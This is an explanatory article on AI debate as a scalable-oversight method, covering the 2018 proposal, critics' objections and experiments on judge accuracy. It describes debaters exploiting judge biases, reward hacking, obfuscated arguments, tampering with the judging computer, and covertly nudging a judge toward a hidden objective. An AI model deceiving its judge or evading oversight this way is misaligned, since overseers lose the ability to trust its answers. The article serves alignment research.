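# Does AI debate reward persuasion over truth? The critics' prediction and the experiments

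## How AI debate works and how experiments score it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems argue before a judge, the judge picks a winner, and each system earns its reward by winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to keep supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still describes debate as one of the field's primary approaches. Critics object that rewarding systems for winning over a judge rewards persuasion, which need not favour the truth.

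### Why a supervisor may be unable to check an answer

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour by rewarding outputs that people approve of. In the common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict those scores. Reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, then trains the first model to produce outputs that score well. This works only if the people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful without necessarily being so.

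People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. There are others they cannot perform but can recognise when a machine does them well, and Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot's backflip. Answers are harder still to judge when their flaws are too subtle for an unaided reader to find. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, mentions software agents working in computer security and agents that coordinate large numbers of industrial robots. Length has since become an obstacle too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post from a Google DeepMind team, that one attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), too many for a person to judge quickly.

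A second AI could point out the flaws, but its criticism may also be wrong in ways the supervisor cannot see, so the criticism needs checking too. Debate is designed to address this by having two systems keep answering each other until the point still in dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle.

### The 2018 game

The basic version has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
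3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum reward), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge's instructions can be as simple as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing". Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then says that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob responds that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can think of nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice may not switch to Hawaii partway through, because dropping Alaska concedes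 that Bali is better than Alaska.

The rule against switching keeps debates short. A full case for Alaska or Bali would branch into weather, beaches, prices and more, with replies to every point. The debate follows only one path through that tree, and the judge relies on each debater to steer towards the opponent's weakest point. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot assess an expert's opening move, but can count the score after a strong opponent has done its best to refute it.

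Whether debate works then depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is so, a debater who says something false gives its opponent a winning reply, and honesty becomes the best strategy for both. The hope is that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues regarded the claim as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting, and listed reasons why human judges might fail.

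They also drew an analogy with complexity theory, in which a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation could settle any problem in the large class PSPACE if both debaters played perfectly, but only problems in the smaller class NP if it judged a single answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates that argument but says research on scalable oversight should focus on learning, meaning how training gets a model to produce correct answers at all.

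### Debate as a way to train models

AI debate was proposed in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, rather than a way for users to question finished ones. The debaters play repeatedly against copies of themselves, as the Go program AlphaZero did, and the judge's verdicts supply the rewards. After training, the game can stop at step 2, and the user receives an answer without a debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton follow the same plan, keeping only the first debater's opening response at deployment.

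The judge usually does not change while the debaters learn. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind that blog post, used a smaller AI model as judge and froze it throughout. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater.) The judge gave eight verdicts on each debate, and if six went to the first debater, it received a reward of 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. The calculation did not include whether the first debater's solution was correct, so truth could affect the reward only through the judge. A judge with predictable weaknesses will therefore reward debaters for exploiting them, which is known as judge hacking.

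Running debates between finished models shows how a judge handles the arguments those models already make, but not what the models would learn to say after many rounds of reward. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe their own tests, which did not train the debaters, as a proxy. They note that the theory's promise of accurate supervision applies only to debaters whose training has converged.

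### A first worked example: debating a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue in words, so the debaters pointed at pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had six, and then the judge decided. The debaters could not lie about what a pixel showed, but the one arguing for the false digit could choose pixels that made a 5 look like a 6.

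The researchers first trained the judge to identify digits from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. They then ran two versions of the debate. In one, the liar had to commit at the start to a single false digit. In the other, the liar made no commitment and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. They repeated both versions with four pixels and a judge trained on four.

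| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar uncommitted | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped the judge in every case, even though a dishonest opponent chose half the evidence. OpenAI's explanation is that an image probably has more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. It matters whether the liar must commit to a false digit in advance, because otherwise it can see which pixels are revealed and switch to whichever false digit fits them. Even with commitment, the test was demanding for the honest player, because the researchers played nine games per image, one for each possible false digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded.

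Smaller rules also affected the results. With six pixels and a liar that did not have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest debater won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest debater could not prove that a digit was not an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

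The experiment is weak evidence about trained debaters because its debaters learned nothing. A search program chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations against the actual judge. The experiment is a fair test of near-perfect play in a tiny game where debaters can't make false statements about the evidence. It provides little evidence about debates in words, where a debater can misdescribe the evidence, flatter the judge or bluster.

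### Formats in later experiments

When language models became good enough to argue, researchers kept the idea of letting debaters see what the judge cannot. In a hidden-text debate, the debaters argue about a text, often a short story, that they can read but the judge sees only in quoted passages. Software marks genuine quotations, much as pixels were guaranteed to be genuine in the MNIST game. Fiction is useful because judges cannot answer from general knowledge. The debaters' extra information stands in for the extra ability of a future AI, though how well it does so is disputed.

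To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues devised consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. They assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, as a worst-case version of RLHF. This baseline is easy to beat, because a judge who always believed the consultant would be right exactly 50% of the time, and a more persuasive consultant pushes accuracy towards that figure. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant picks its own answer, so a judge who always agrees matches the consultant's accuracy. That is a tougher comparison when the consultant is a strong model.

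Several recent designs replace the two preset answers with a proposer and a critic. The proposer writes its own solution to a problem, the critic argues against it, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. Protocols differ in how strictly they require the critic to oppose the solution. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with the proposer.

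### What the experiments measure

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the verdict matches the known correct answer. Persuasiveness is how often a debater wins the verdict, whichever side is right. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, stress that measuring persuasiveness requires no answer key, so developers could measure it, and train for it, on questions nobody can answer. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, they ran each pairing twice with the sides swapped.

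The truth advantage, which connects the two measures, is how much more often a debater wins when arguing for the correct answer than when arguing for a wrong one. Suppose a model debates a copy of itself on 100 questions and the judge picks the correct answer on 76. Judge accuracy is 76%. The model won 76% of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 24% when arguing for a wrong one, so its truth advantage is 52 percentage points. A model's overall win rate against a copy of itself is always 50%, so researchers measure persuasiveness by having different debaters compete. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) states that for debate to work, truthful arguments should have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge.

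Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's solutions that are correct, whatever the judge decides. It can change independently of judge accuracy. If 80 of a proposer's 100 solutions are correct and a critic persuades the judge to reject all 100, proposer accuracy is 80% and judge accuracy is 20%. Proposer accuracy matters more to anyone who plans to use the proposer's answers without debate after training, though a judge that is wrong this often may not train the proposer well.

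Accuracy can also mislead when a sample is lopsided. With the same 80 correct solutions, a judge who approved everything would score 80%. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two. The judge who approved everything would get about 0.44 out of 1. The Google DeepMind paper uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The paper treats a fall in that coefficient during training as the sign of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting errors in how a system awards it.

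### Best-of-N, a cheap stand-in for training

Full training runs are expensive, so many experiments approximate them with best-of-N, in which a model generates N candidate arguments or answers and the researchers keep the one that a judge, or a model imitating the judge, scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the judge likes. In a pool of 50 candidates, a single random draw picks the judge's favourite 2% of the time, while the best of ten draws, with each candidate returned to the pool, is the favourite about 18% of the time.

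Arcadia Alignment, a research group that uses best-of-N to test debate rules before running RL, argues that the method shows which way training would push a model. The group acknowledges that best-of-N makes a new selection for each question, whereas RL changes the model itself and may favour a trick that fools the judge on every question. A good result under best-of-N is therefore weaker evidence than a good result after training, particularly about judge hacking.

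### Elo ratings and the point in dispute

Khan and colleagues express persuasiveness in Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. Each debater has a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts who will win:

win chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the debater's rating minus its opponent's. Debaters with equal ratings each win 50% of the time. A lead of 100 points raises the expected win rate to 64%, and a lead of 200 raises it to 76%. The researchers run a tournament and find the ratings that best fit the results. They also give each debater two more ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. The truth advantage, in Elo points, is the rating for correct answers minus the rating for wrong ones. All these ratings are relative to a particular judge, since a debater that persuades one judge may not persuade another.

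The formula uses only the gap between the two ratings, so raising both equally doesn't change the judge's accuracy. Suppose a model's rating is 100 points higher when it defends the truth, so that a judge watching it debate a copy of itself is right 64% of the time. Training that adds 150 points to both ratings makes the model far more persuasive but leaves the judge's accuracy at 64%. If training instead adds 150 points to the honest rating and 50 to the dishonest one, the gap grows to 200 and the judge is right 76% of the time. If those gains are reversed, the gap closes and the judge is right half the time. Critics of debate expect training to help the dishonest side more, while defenders expect the honest side's lead to grow.

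## What the critics predicted and what defenders answered

Critics of AI debate predict that training debaters to win will make them better at swaying judges, but not better at being right. Irving and colleagues raised a version of this worry in their 2018 proposal, which lists reasons the method might fail, beginning with the possibility that "humans believe whatever they want to hear". Both camps therefore accept that judges make mistakes, but they disagree about whether a capable opponent would stop a debater from exploiting them.

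The critics' argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a debater for the judge's verdict, whether or not the verdict is correct.
2. Judges make some errors predictably, so some false or misleading arguments reliably win.
3. Training finds those arguments, because it makes whatever wins more frequent.
4. An opponent prevents this only if exposing a trick is easier than performing it.

### Does a reward for winning reward lying?

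Irving and colleagues point out that debaters in their game don't have to lie. They choose their own answers and may choose the same one, unlike in a court case or a school debating competition, where someone usually has to defend the weaker side. A debater that faces a correct answer can therefore agree with it and compete to support it better. The researchers would also tell judges to penalise any misleading statement that an opponent exposes, even if that leaves the original question unanswered.

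Early critics doubted that judges could apply this penalty reliably, since a judge who does not recognise a misleading statement cannot punish it. The zero-sum reward also gives a debater that has run out of honest arguments a reason to try a trick. It loses if it concedes, whereas a trick may win and leaves it no worse off if the judge detects it. Defenders can reply that good training would keep debaters out of this position, because a debater that keeps losing with wrong answers will learn to start with right ones.

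Many experiments assign one debater a wrong answer instead of letting it choose which answer to defend. Irving and colleagues recommended this for tests with human debaters, who might otherwise both tell the truth out of habit. If an assigned liar wins 24% of its debates, it has fooled the judge in those debates, but a debater free to choose would still do much better by telling the truth. Lying becomes the better strategy only when liars win more than half the time.

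Critics also objected to the rule that debaters may not change their answers. If Alice realises partway through the holiday debate that Hawaii is better than both proposed destinations, the judge still ends up with Bali. Irving and colleagues concede that this is unnatural in a human discussion, where people learn from each other. But they are interested in the end of training, when both debaters already know the best arguments and Alice would have proposed Hawaii at the start. Their reply may be right about fully trained debaters, but it does little to answer the objection for partly trained ones.

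If neither debater can establish an answer but the judge must still pick a winner, the judge can reward little except persuasion. The 2018 paper therefore proposes that judges reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that nobody could do better in the time available. If it didn't have to argue this, a debater could plead ignorance on every question. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but they might not notice when a debater confidently answers a question it should have called unanswerable and its opponent cannot win by pointing that out.

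### Belief bias and other errors by judges

The first error Irving and colleagues discuss is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. One example is the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The reasoning is invalid, since both premises would still be true if roses were fish, but it is easy to accept because the conclusion is true.

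Debate is vulnerable to this bias because each debate follows a single line of argument. Suppose Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob has to refute it, but his refutation may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The judge may then remain unconvinced even though Bob is right and Alice knows it.

The proposal suggests five possible remedies:

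- Several randomly chosen judges could vote.
- Developers could give more weight to people who judge well. Psychologists have partly predicted belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
- Different instructions or conditions might help. In one study, people scored higher on science tests when the instructions directed them to what is known and away from what they believe. Studies of time pressure disagree about whether it affects belief bias.
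- Developers could learn which questions people judge badly and avoid relying on debate for those.
- Training or practice might make people better judges.

Voting helps only with errors that differ from person to person. If three judges each have an independent 70% chance of being right, their majority is right about 78% of the time. If a common misconception reduces each judge's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Belief bias often causes such shared errors, because people in the same society share many beliefs. Avoiding the questions that people judge badly is a better remedy, but developers would need to identify those questions without an answer key.

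Irving and colleagues expect the best debating strategies to include attempts to influence the judge's belief bias, which "would help if it is easier to reduce belief bias than to amplify it". An honest debater might ask the judge to consider the reasoning before looking at the conclusion, while a dishonest one might remind the judge how obvious the conclusion seems. In effect, critics and defenders disagree about which of these would work better.

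The defenders' case does not require perfect judges. According to the complexity-theory analogy, once judges pass some threshold of ability, the main limit on what debate can achieve is the debaters' ability. Whether people are above that threshold is an open question, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge. A critic can add that the threshold may rise as models improve, so a person who reliably judges debates between today's models may judge badly when much more capable models argue.

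Moral and philosophical questions are harder for debate than factual ones. The 2018 paper acknowledges that someone could trust debate to decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, yet doubt that it can correct people's mistaken moral views. Debaters arguing about a photograph can eventually reveal part of it, but a moral disagreement may have nothing comparable to reveal, and people might reach different conclusions depending on which considerations they hear first. A debater could then influence the conclusion by choosing the order of its points, without saying anything false. The paper suggests testing this by comparing debates of one, two and three steps on topics where people's unaided answers are biased, to see whether the bias shrinks.

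### Will training find the judge's weaknesses?

If making unsupported claims in a confident tone wins debates slightly more often than a careful tone does, reinforcement learning will make the confident tone more common, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

A more severe objection concerns debaters that plan. A system that pursues victory as a goal and is capable enough to find arguments its judge cannot understand may also find ways to win without arguing, such as tampering with the computer that runs the judge. The theory of debate assumes that a debater can affect the verdict only through its statements, so it offers no protection here. Developers would need separate security measures.

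Defenders expect self-play to improve honest debaters as well. When a model argues against a copy of itself, its opponent can use all the same tricks. Irving and colleagues describe self-play as a natural curriculum, in which each debater at first needs only to beat a very weak opponent and then has to improve as its opponent does. They cite the success of self-play in Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2.

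"AI safety via debate" compares debate to board games and says that AlphaZero can be seen as a debater whose human judge has been replaced by the rules of Go. Those rules always count the score correctly, so no move can win by causing a scoring mistake. Success at Go is therefore good evidence that self-play finds strong strategies, but it doesn't show what those strategies look like when the judge can be fooled.

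Training might also fail to settle on honesty even if honesty is the best strategy. The 2018 paper describes how this could happen. Once debaters learn to be honest, they stop meeting dishonest opponents and forget how to answer them. A debater that then happens to try a lie wins with it, and lying spreads again. The defenders' argument therefore requires both a game in which honesty is the best strategy and a training method that stays close to honesty after reaching it.

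### Is a trick easier to expose than to perform?

Whether training reinforces a trick depends on how often opponents expose it. Suppose a debater using a certain trick wins 90% of the time when the opponent fails to expose it, and never wins when the opponent succeeds. A model that debates copies of itself wins half its debates on average, so training tends to reinforce the trick if debaters using it win more than half the time. If opponents expose the trick in a third of debates, its users win 60% of the time and it becomes more common. If opponents expose it in half of debates, its users win 45% of the time and it becomes rarer. The break-even exposure rate is about 44%. Exposing the trick means convincing the judge, so an opponent that spots it but cannot explain it does not count.

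Defenders expect false claims to be easy to expose, at least in some subjects, because an opponent can narrow a large dispute to a small one. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. Bob asks for the number up to 50, and Alice correctly answers 15. She is now committed to 11 primes between 51 and 100, when there are only 10, so Bob challenges that half. They keep dividing the range until Alice has to claim that a single number is prime, perhaps 91. The judge checks it and finds that 91 is 7 times 13.

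This takes about seven divisions for a range of 100 numbers and about 40 for a range of a trillion. The judge only needs to add, subtract and check one number at the end. Alice has to put the lie somewhere, and Bob can find it wherever she puts it.

Something similar can work when the judge doesn't understand the subject. The proposal's example is a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debaters narrow it until they agree on three statements about "functors" and "adjoints" and disagree only about whether a fourth follows from them. A judge who has never heard of either term may still be able to see that the fourth follows, because the step is ordinary logic.

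The researchers also tried a version in which two human debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a human judge saw only what the debaters revealed. The debaters could talk freely and draw rectangles on a blank background, but each could reveal only one pixel. In one example, Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, replies that it is a blade of grass beside a dog. Alice points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs another lie to protect the first, and each new lie has to fit more of the picture. The one-pixel limit is less restrictive than it seems, because a debater who hears a false claim about a pixel's colour can reveal that pixel and win, and a debater who doesn't do so has in effect accepted the claim.

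Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game once the players knew how to play. They played it informally and reported no win rates, so it is only an encouraging demonstration. The photograph also made the task easier for the honest player, since every dispute ended with a pixel that nobody could misrepresent.

Many practical arguments do not divide so neatly. A doctor may base a diagnosis on ten weak signs, and an opponent who discredits one of them has not shown that the diagnosis is wrong. The 2018 paper suggests that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other debater overstated it. It also warns that people often find arguments from probability hard to judge.

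Judges may not follow the rules. A debater is supposed to win by showing that one of the opponent's arguments is flawed, whereas competitive debating penalises speakers who leave any argument unanswered. If Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice proves that the weaker one is misleading, the judge should side with Alice but may still believe Bob's powerful point. Irving and colleagues suggest giving judges explicit instructions, though these may not be enough to overcome the effect of a moving argument.

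Obfuscated arguments would be another problem, even if judges were perfectly rational. In such an argument, a debater supports a false conclusion with so many plausible steps that nobody can find the faulty one. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to point to the mistake. The lie is then easier to tell than to refute, which contradicts the central claim of the 2018 proposal.

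Theorists have partly answered this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in 2025 that a variant called prover-estimator debate lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as a dishonest one, if the question being debated meets a condition called stability. Irving, the lead author of the original debate proposal, has since written in a forum comment that the first debater must also know how to answer claims correctly. In a separate comment, he conceded that later experiments on scalable oversight were "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments. An experiment in which debate works therefore does not show that obfuscation has been solved, because the experiment may have been too small or its questions too simple for obfuscation to appear.

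### How much defenders claim for debate

Defenders have become more explicit about what debate needs to work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, outlines how a developer might one day argue that a model trained by debate is safe. It starts from the premise that reinforcement learning could make the debaters honest if the debate game rewards honesty.

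The summary of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* says that debate needs three things to solve outer alignment, the problem of giving a system a training objective that rewards the behaviour its developers want. Training must explore enough strategies to find the honest ones that win, researchers must solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, and the human input must be good. Even then, the system might learn something other than the objective, a problem known as inner alignment. The paper proposes continuing to train the system while it is in use, which the summary says is sufficient only in low-stakes settings, where individual mistakes do little harm.

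This position is narrower than the idea that competition between debaters will produce honesty on its own. Defenders who hold it also concede part of the critics' case, since a judge with systematic biases does not provide good human input. The remaining disagreement is over whether researchers can meet these conditions in time, and for systems much more capable than people.

That disagreement was evident in August 2026, when Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI alignment, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Irving was by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), each began by stating views he expected the other to reject, and the other raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said that superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people,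 was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving indicated strong disagreement.

Yudkowsky's statement is much broader than the prediction about persuasion. If it is right, debate could fail because institutions are careless or rushed, even if judges can tell honest debaters from dishonest ones. Experimental results on debate, good or bad, would therefore not settle whether he is right.

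### Steering a judge who reaches the right verdict

Both sides of this dispute usually treat a correct verdict as success. Holland, Zhu and Xue, of the Australian science agency CSIRO, argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that a debater could win with a correct answer and still use the debate for another purpose. In their example, a debater proves that an unsafe bridge is unsafe. Several sets of evidence would prove this, and the debater picks the one that also points to neglected maintenance as the cause. Nobody asked about the cause, and the opponent has no reason to challenge a sound case.

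The paper uses "task objective" for the aim of winning and "latent objective" for the additional aim. The danger arises when many arguments would win and some serve the latent objective better than others.

Their example concerns a search, but it works equally well with invoices. Suppose a company has two departments with 500 invoices each. One department has 30 faulty invoices and the other has 10, but the judge does not know which is which. The judge asks an AI system to find one faulty invoice. The system checks invoices at random until it finds one, so its answer is always correct. The invoice has a 75% chance of coming from the department with more errors. A judge who began with no opinion about the two departments can now be 75% confident that the invoice's department has more errors, although the judge did not ask about that.

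The system can strengthen the signal by searching unevenly, and its answer will still be correct every time. If it knows which department has more errors and makes 60% of its checks there, the chance that the faulty invoice comes from that department rises to about 82%.

The hint is true here, but the same freedom would also allow a misleading one. A system that searched only the better department would still return a faulty invoice, and a judge who assumed a random search would then be 75% confident in the wrong conclusion about the departments. Holland and colleagues do not analyse this case, but it is closer to what critics of debate fear.

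Their main result is about a formal debate over a long calculation, in which some steps may depend on human judgement. At each step, the first debater states the probability that the next bit (a 0 or a 1) will be a 1. The second debater makes its own estimate and may challenge the stated figure. If it does, the judge samples that one step repeatedly and rules against the first debater if the figure is too far off. If there is no challenge, the last bit of the calculation decides the debate. The judge can therefore oversee a calculation that would be far too long to repeat.

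The debaters estimate these probabilities from samples, so the rules have to allow small errors. A debater with a latent objective can use that allowance. Let Q be the hidden fact it wants to convey, with a value of +1 or −1. At each step it reports:

reported probability = honest estimate + Δ × Q

Holland and colleagues prove that if the size of the nudge, Δ, is smaller than 1/(16d), the nudge hardly affects who wins. Even against an honest opponent, the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the calculation itself would end in a 1. In the theorem, d is at least 150, and it is larger for calculations that are more sensitive to small errors. The largest nudge the theorem covers is therefore about 0.04 percentage points, so the debater would report a probability of 50% as roughly 50.04% or 49.96%.

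Each report reveals little, but the nudges all point in the same direction. The information about Q in the judge's record grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the nudge and T is the number of steps, until there is nothing more to reveal. With a nudge of 1/2400, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so this figure is only a rough guide to the scale.

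The proposed defence lets the opponent challenge a pattern as well as a single figure, by asking the judge to average the errors over a window of recent steps. Honest errors tend to cancel out in the average, while deliberate nudges add up. With a window of 256 steps, the new rule catches nudges of 1/(16d), the size at which the original guarantee for the nudging debater ends. A debater using a nudge at least that large would win at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a correct claim would win at least three in five. Halving the smallest nudge the rule is sure to catch requires a window four times as long, which means more work for the judge.

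The paper supports a narrower conclusion than its title might suggest. Its formal debater does not make only true statements, since each report is slightly wrong by design. The theorem measures how much the record reveals about a side question, not whether a judge notices the hint or changes a belief because of it. It applies to calculations in which every step is uncertain, with a probability between 1% and 99%. Still, the distinction between a correct verdict and a harmless debate is sound, and an experiment that measures only judge accuracy would miss this kind of influence.

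### Four testable claims

The prediction that debate rewards persuasion over truth combines several claims, which could turn out differently:

1. Debate leaves judges no more accurate than they were without it.
2. Judges become less accurate as debaters become more persuasive.
3. Training debaters to win teaches them tricks that fool the judge.
4. Debate works with today's models but fails once debaters are far more capable than their judges.

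Whether debate helps depends on what it is compared with. Judges might be more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but less accurate than if they had accepted a strong model's answer. And if a judge of debates sees quotations from a hidden text while a judge working alone sees none of it, some of the improvement comes from the quotations.

The critics predicted that judges would become less accurate as debaters became more persuasive, so testing this requires several debaters of different strength arguing before the same judge. The prediction can be true even if debate is useful. Suppose a judge is right 55% of the time alone, 80% after hearing weak debaters and 70% after hearing persuasive ones. Debate helps in both cases, but accuracy still falls as the debaters become more persuasive. If accuracy rises instead, that supports the defenders' view that skill benefits the honest side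 more, at least for that judge and that range of debaters.

Neither result settles what training would teach, because researchers can vary persuasiveness with best-of-N sampling or a larger model, without training against the judge. To test whether rewarding wins teaches debaters tricks, researchers have to train them on a judge's verdicts and then compare those verdicts with the correct answers. A growing gap between the two during training would support the critics, as would more frequent false evidence or empty confidence. Training could also teach some tricks but improve honest arguments more, in which case the critics would be right about the tricks but wrong about their effect on accuracy.

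The claim about much more capable debaters is the hardest to test because researchers do not yet have such systems. Experiments can use weaker judges and stronger debaters and measure whether accuracy falls as the gap grows. Many also give debaters information hidden from the judge, which Irving and colleagues describe as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". These advantages are not equivalent, because a judge can often check a missing fact once someone reveals it but may be unable to follow a line of reasoning even when every step is written out.

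## Human debaters arguing over a hidden story

Before language models could argue well, researchers tested debate with human debaters. At OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano (*Writeup*, 2020) had people argue over counterintuitive physics questions and ran into the problem of obfuscated arguments. A group at New York University then gave debaters an advantage over the judges that is easier to control. The debaters had read a long story that the judges had either skimmed or not seen.

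### The QuALITY questions

The stories come from *QuALITY* (2021), a set of reading-comprehension questions published by Pang, Parrish and colleagues. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or work experience in literature or teaching. The writers read texts averaging about 5,000 tokens, mostly science fiction stories, and wrote questions with four possible answers. To find the questions that need a proper reading, the researchers gave five people 45 seconds each to skim or search the text. About half of the 6,737 questions count as hard, meaning that most of the five people got them wrong.

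The answer key is the majority answer of people who read the whole text without a time limit. When three new readers voted on a sample of the hard questions, they agreed with the key 89.1% of the time. Even a judge who understood a story perfectly would therefore disagree with the key on some questions. The debate experiments keep two of the four answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one.

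### One round of arguments, then two

In the first experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for one answer or the other. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets copied from the story. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

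The 194 judges were online crowd workers who had 90 seconds per question, with the whole story on screen. They saw either the story alone, the story with both sides' snippets, or the story with both snippets and arguments. The researchers sorted the questions into three groups by the method used to choose the wrong answer, and in every group the judges did slightly worse with snippets and arguments than with snippets alone. In the largest group, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments.

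The judges' preference for longer arguments gives the critics of debate some support. Judges chose an answer about 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in its argument, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than those for wrong ones. Many judges distrusted the arguments altogether, and 21 of the 91 who completed a survey said they had ignored them.

Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments failed because the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the other side's case. Bowman (2022) announced the finding in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, and later added that a follow-up with counter-arguments also had a negative result.

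In that follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), new writers read both original arguments and wrote a counter-argument to one of them. The researchers tried out 32 judges and kept the best 16, who had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. After reading the arguments and counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. With only the story and the snippets, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it almost vanished when the researchers changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure.

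When Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments out of ten, each type averaged above seven, and most counter-arguments answered the argument they attacked, so poor writing does not seem to explain the result. They suspected that the questions were the cause. On a question of fact, a writer defending the wrong answer had to lie or quote out of context, and was at a strong disadvantage. But some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a good writer could make a fair case for either answer.

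Both experiments compared debate with a strong baseline, because the judges who saw no arguments still had the story and the quotations that both sides had picked. The results suggest that the debaters' arguments added nothing to those quotations. Hearing from two sides may still help, since the quotations alone raised accuracy by about five points in the first experiment.

### Longer debates with a judge who asks questions

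Michael and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier experiments, changed most of the design. Their judges could not see the story. The 19 participants both debated and judged, and 12 of them were on the university's debate team. Debates had no fixed length, and after each round the judge could question either side, ask for a particular passage or end the debate.

On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The software highlighted the quotes and listed them in story order. A debater could still misread a passage, leave out its context or invent events in the unhighlighted text.

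The judge stated a probability for each answer after every round, and the researchers ranked judges by this score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge extended the debate. A judge who stays at 50% and never extends the debate scores −1. A judge who extends it twice and ends 90% sure scores −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong, so being confidently wrong lowers the score far more than admitting doubt. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave their answer, so their ranking depended only on how well they persuaded the judge.

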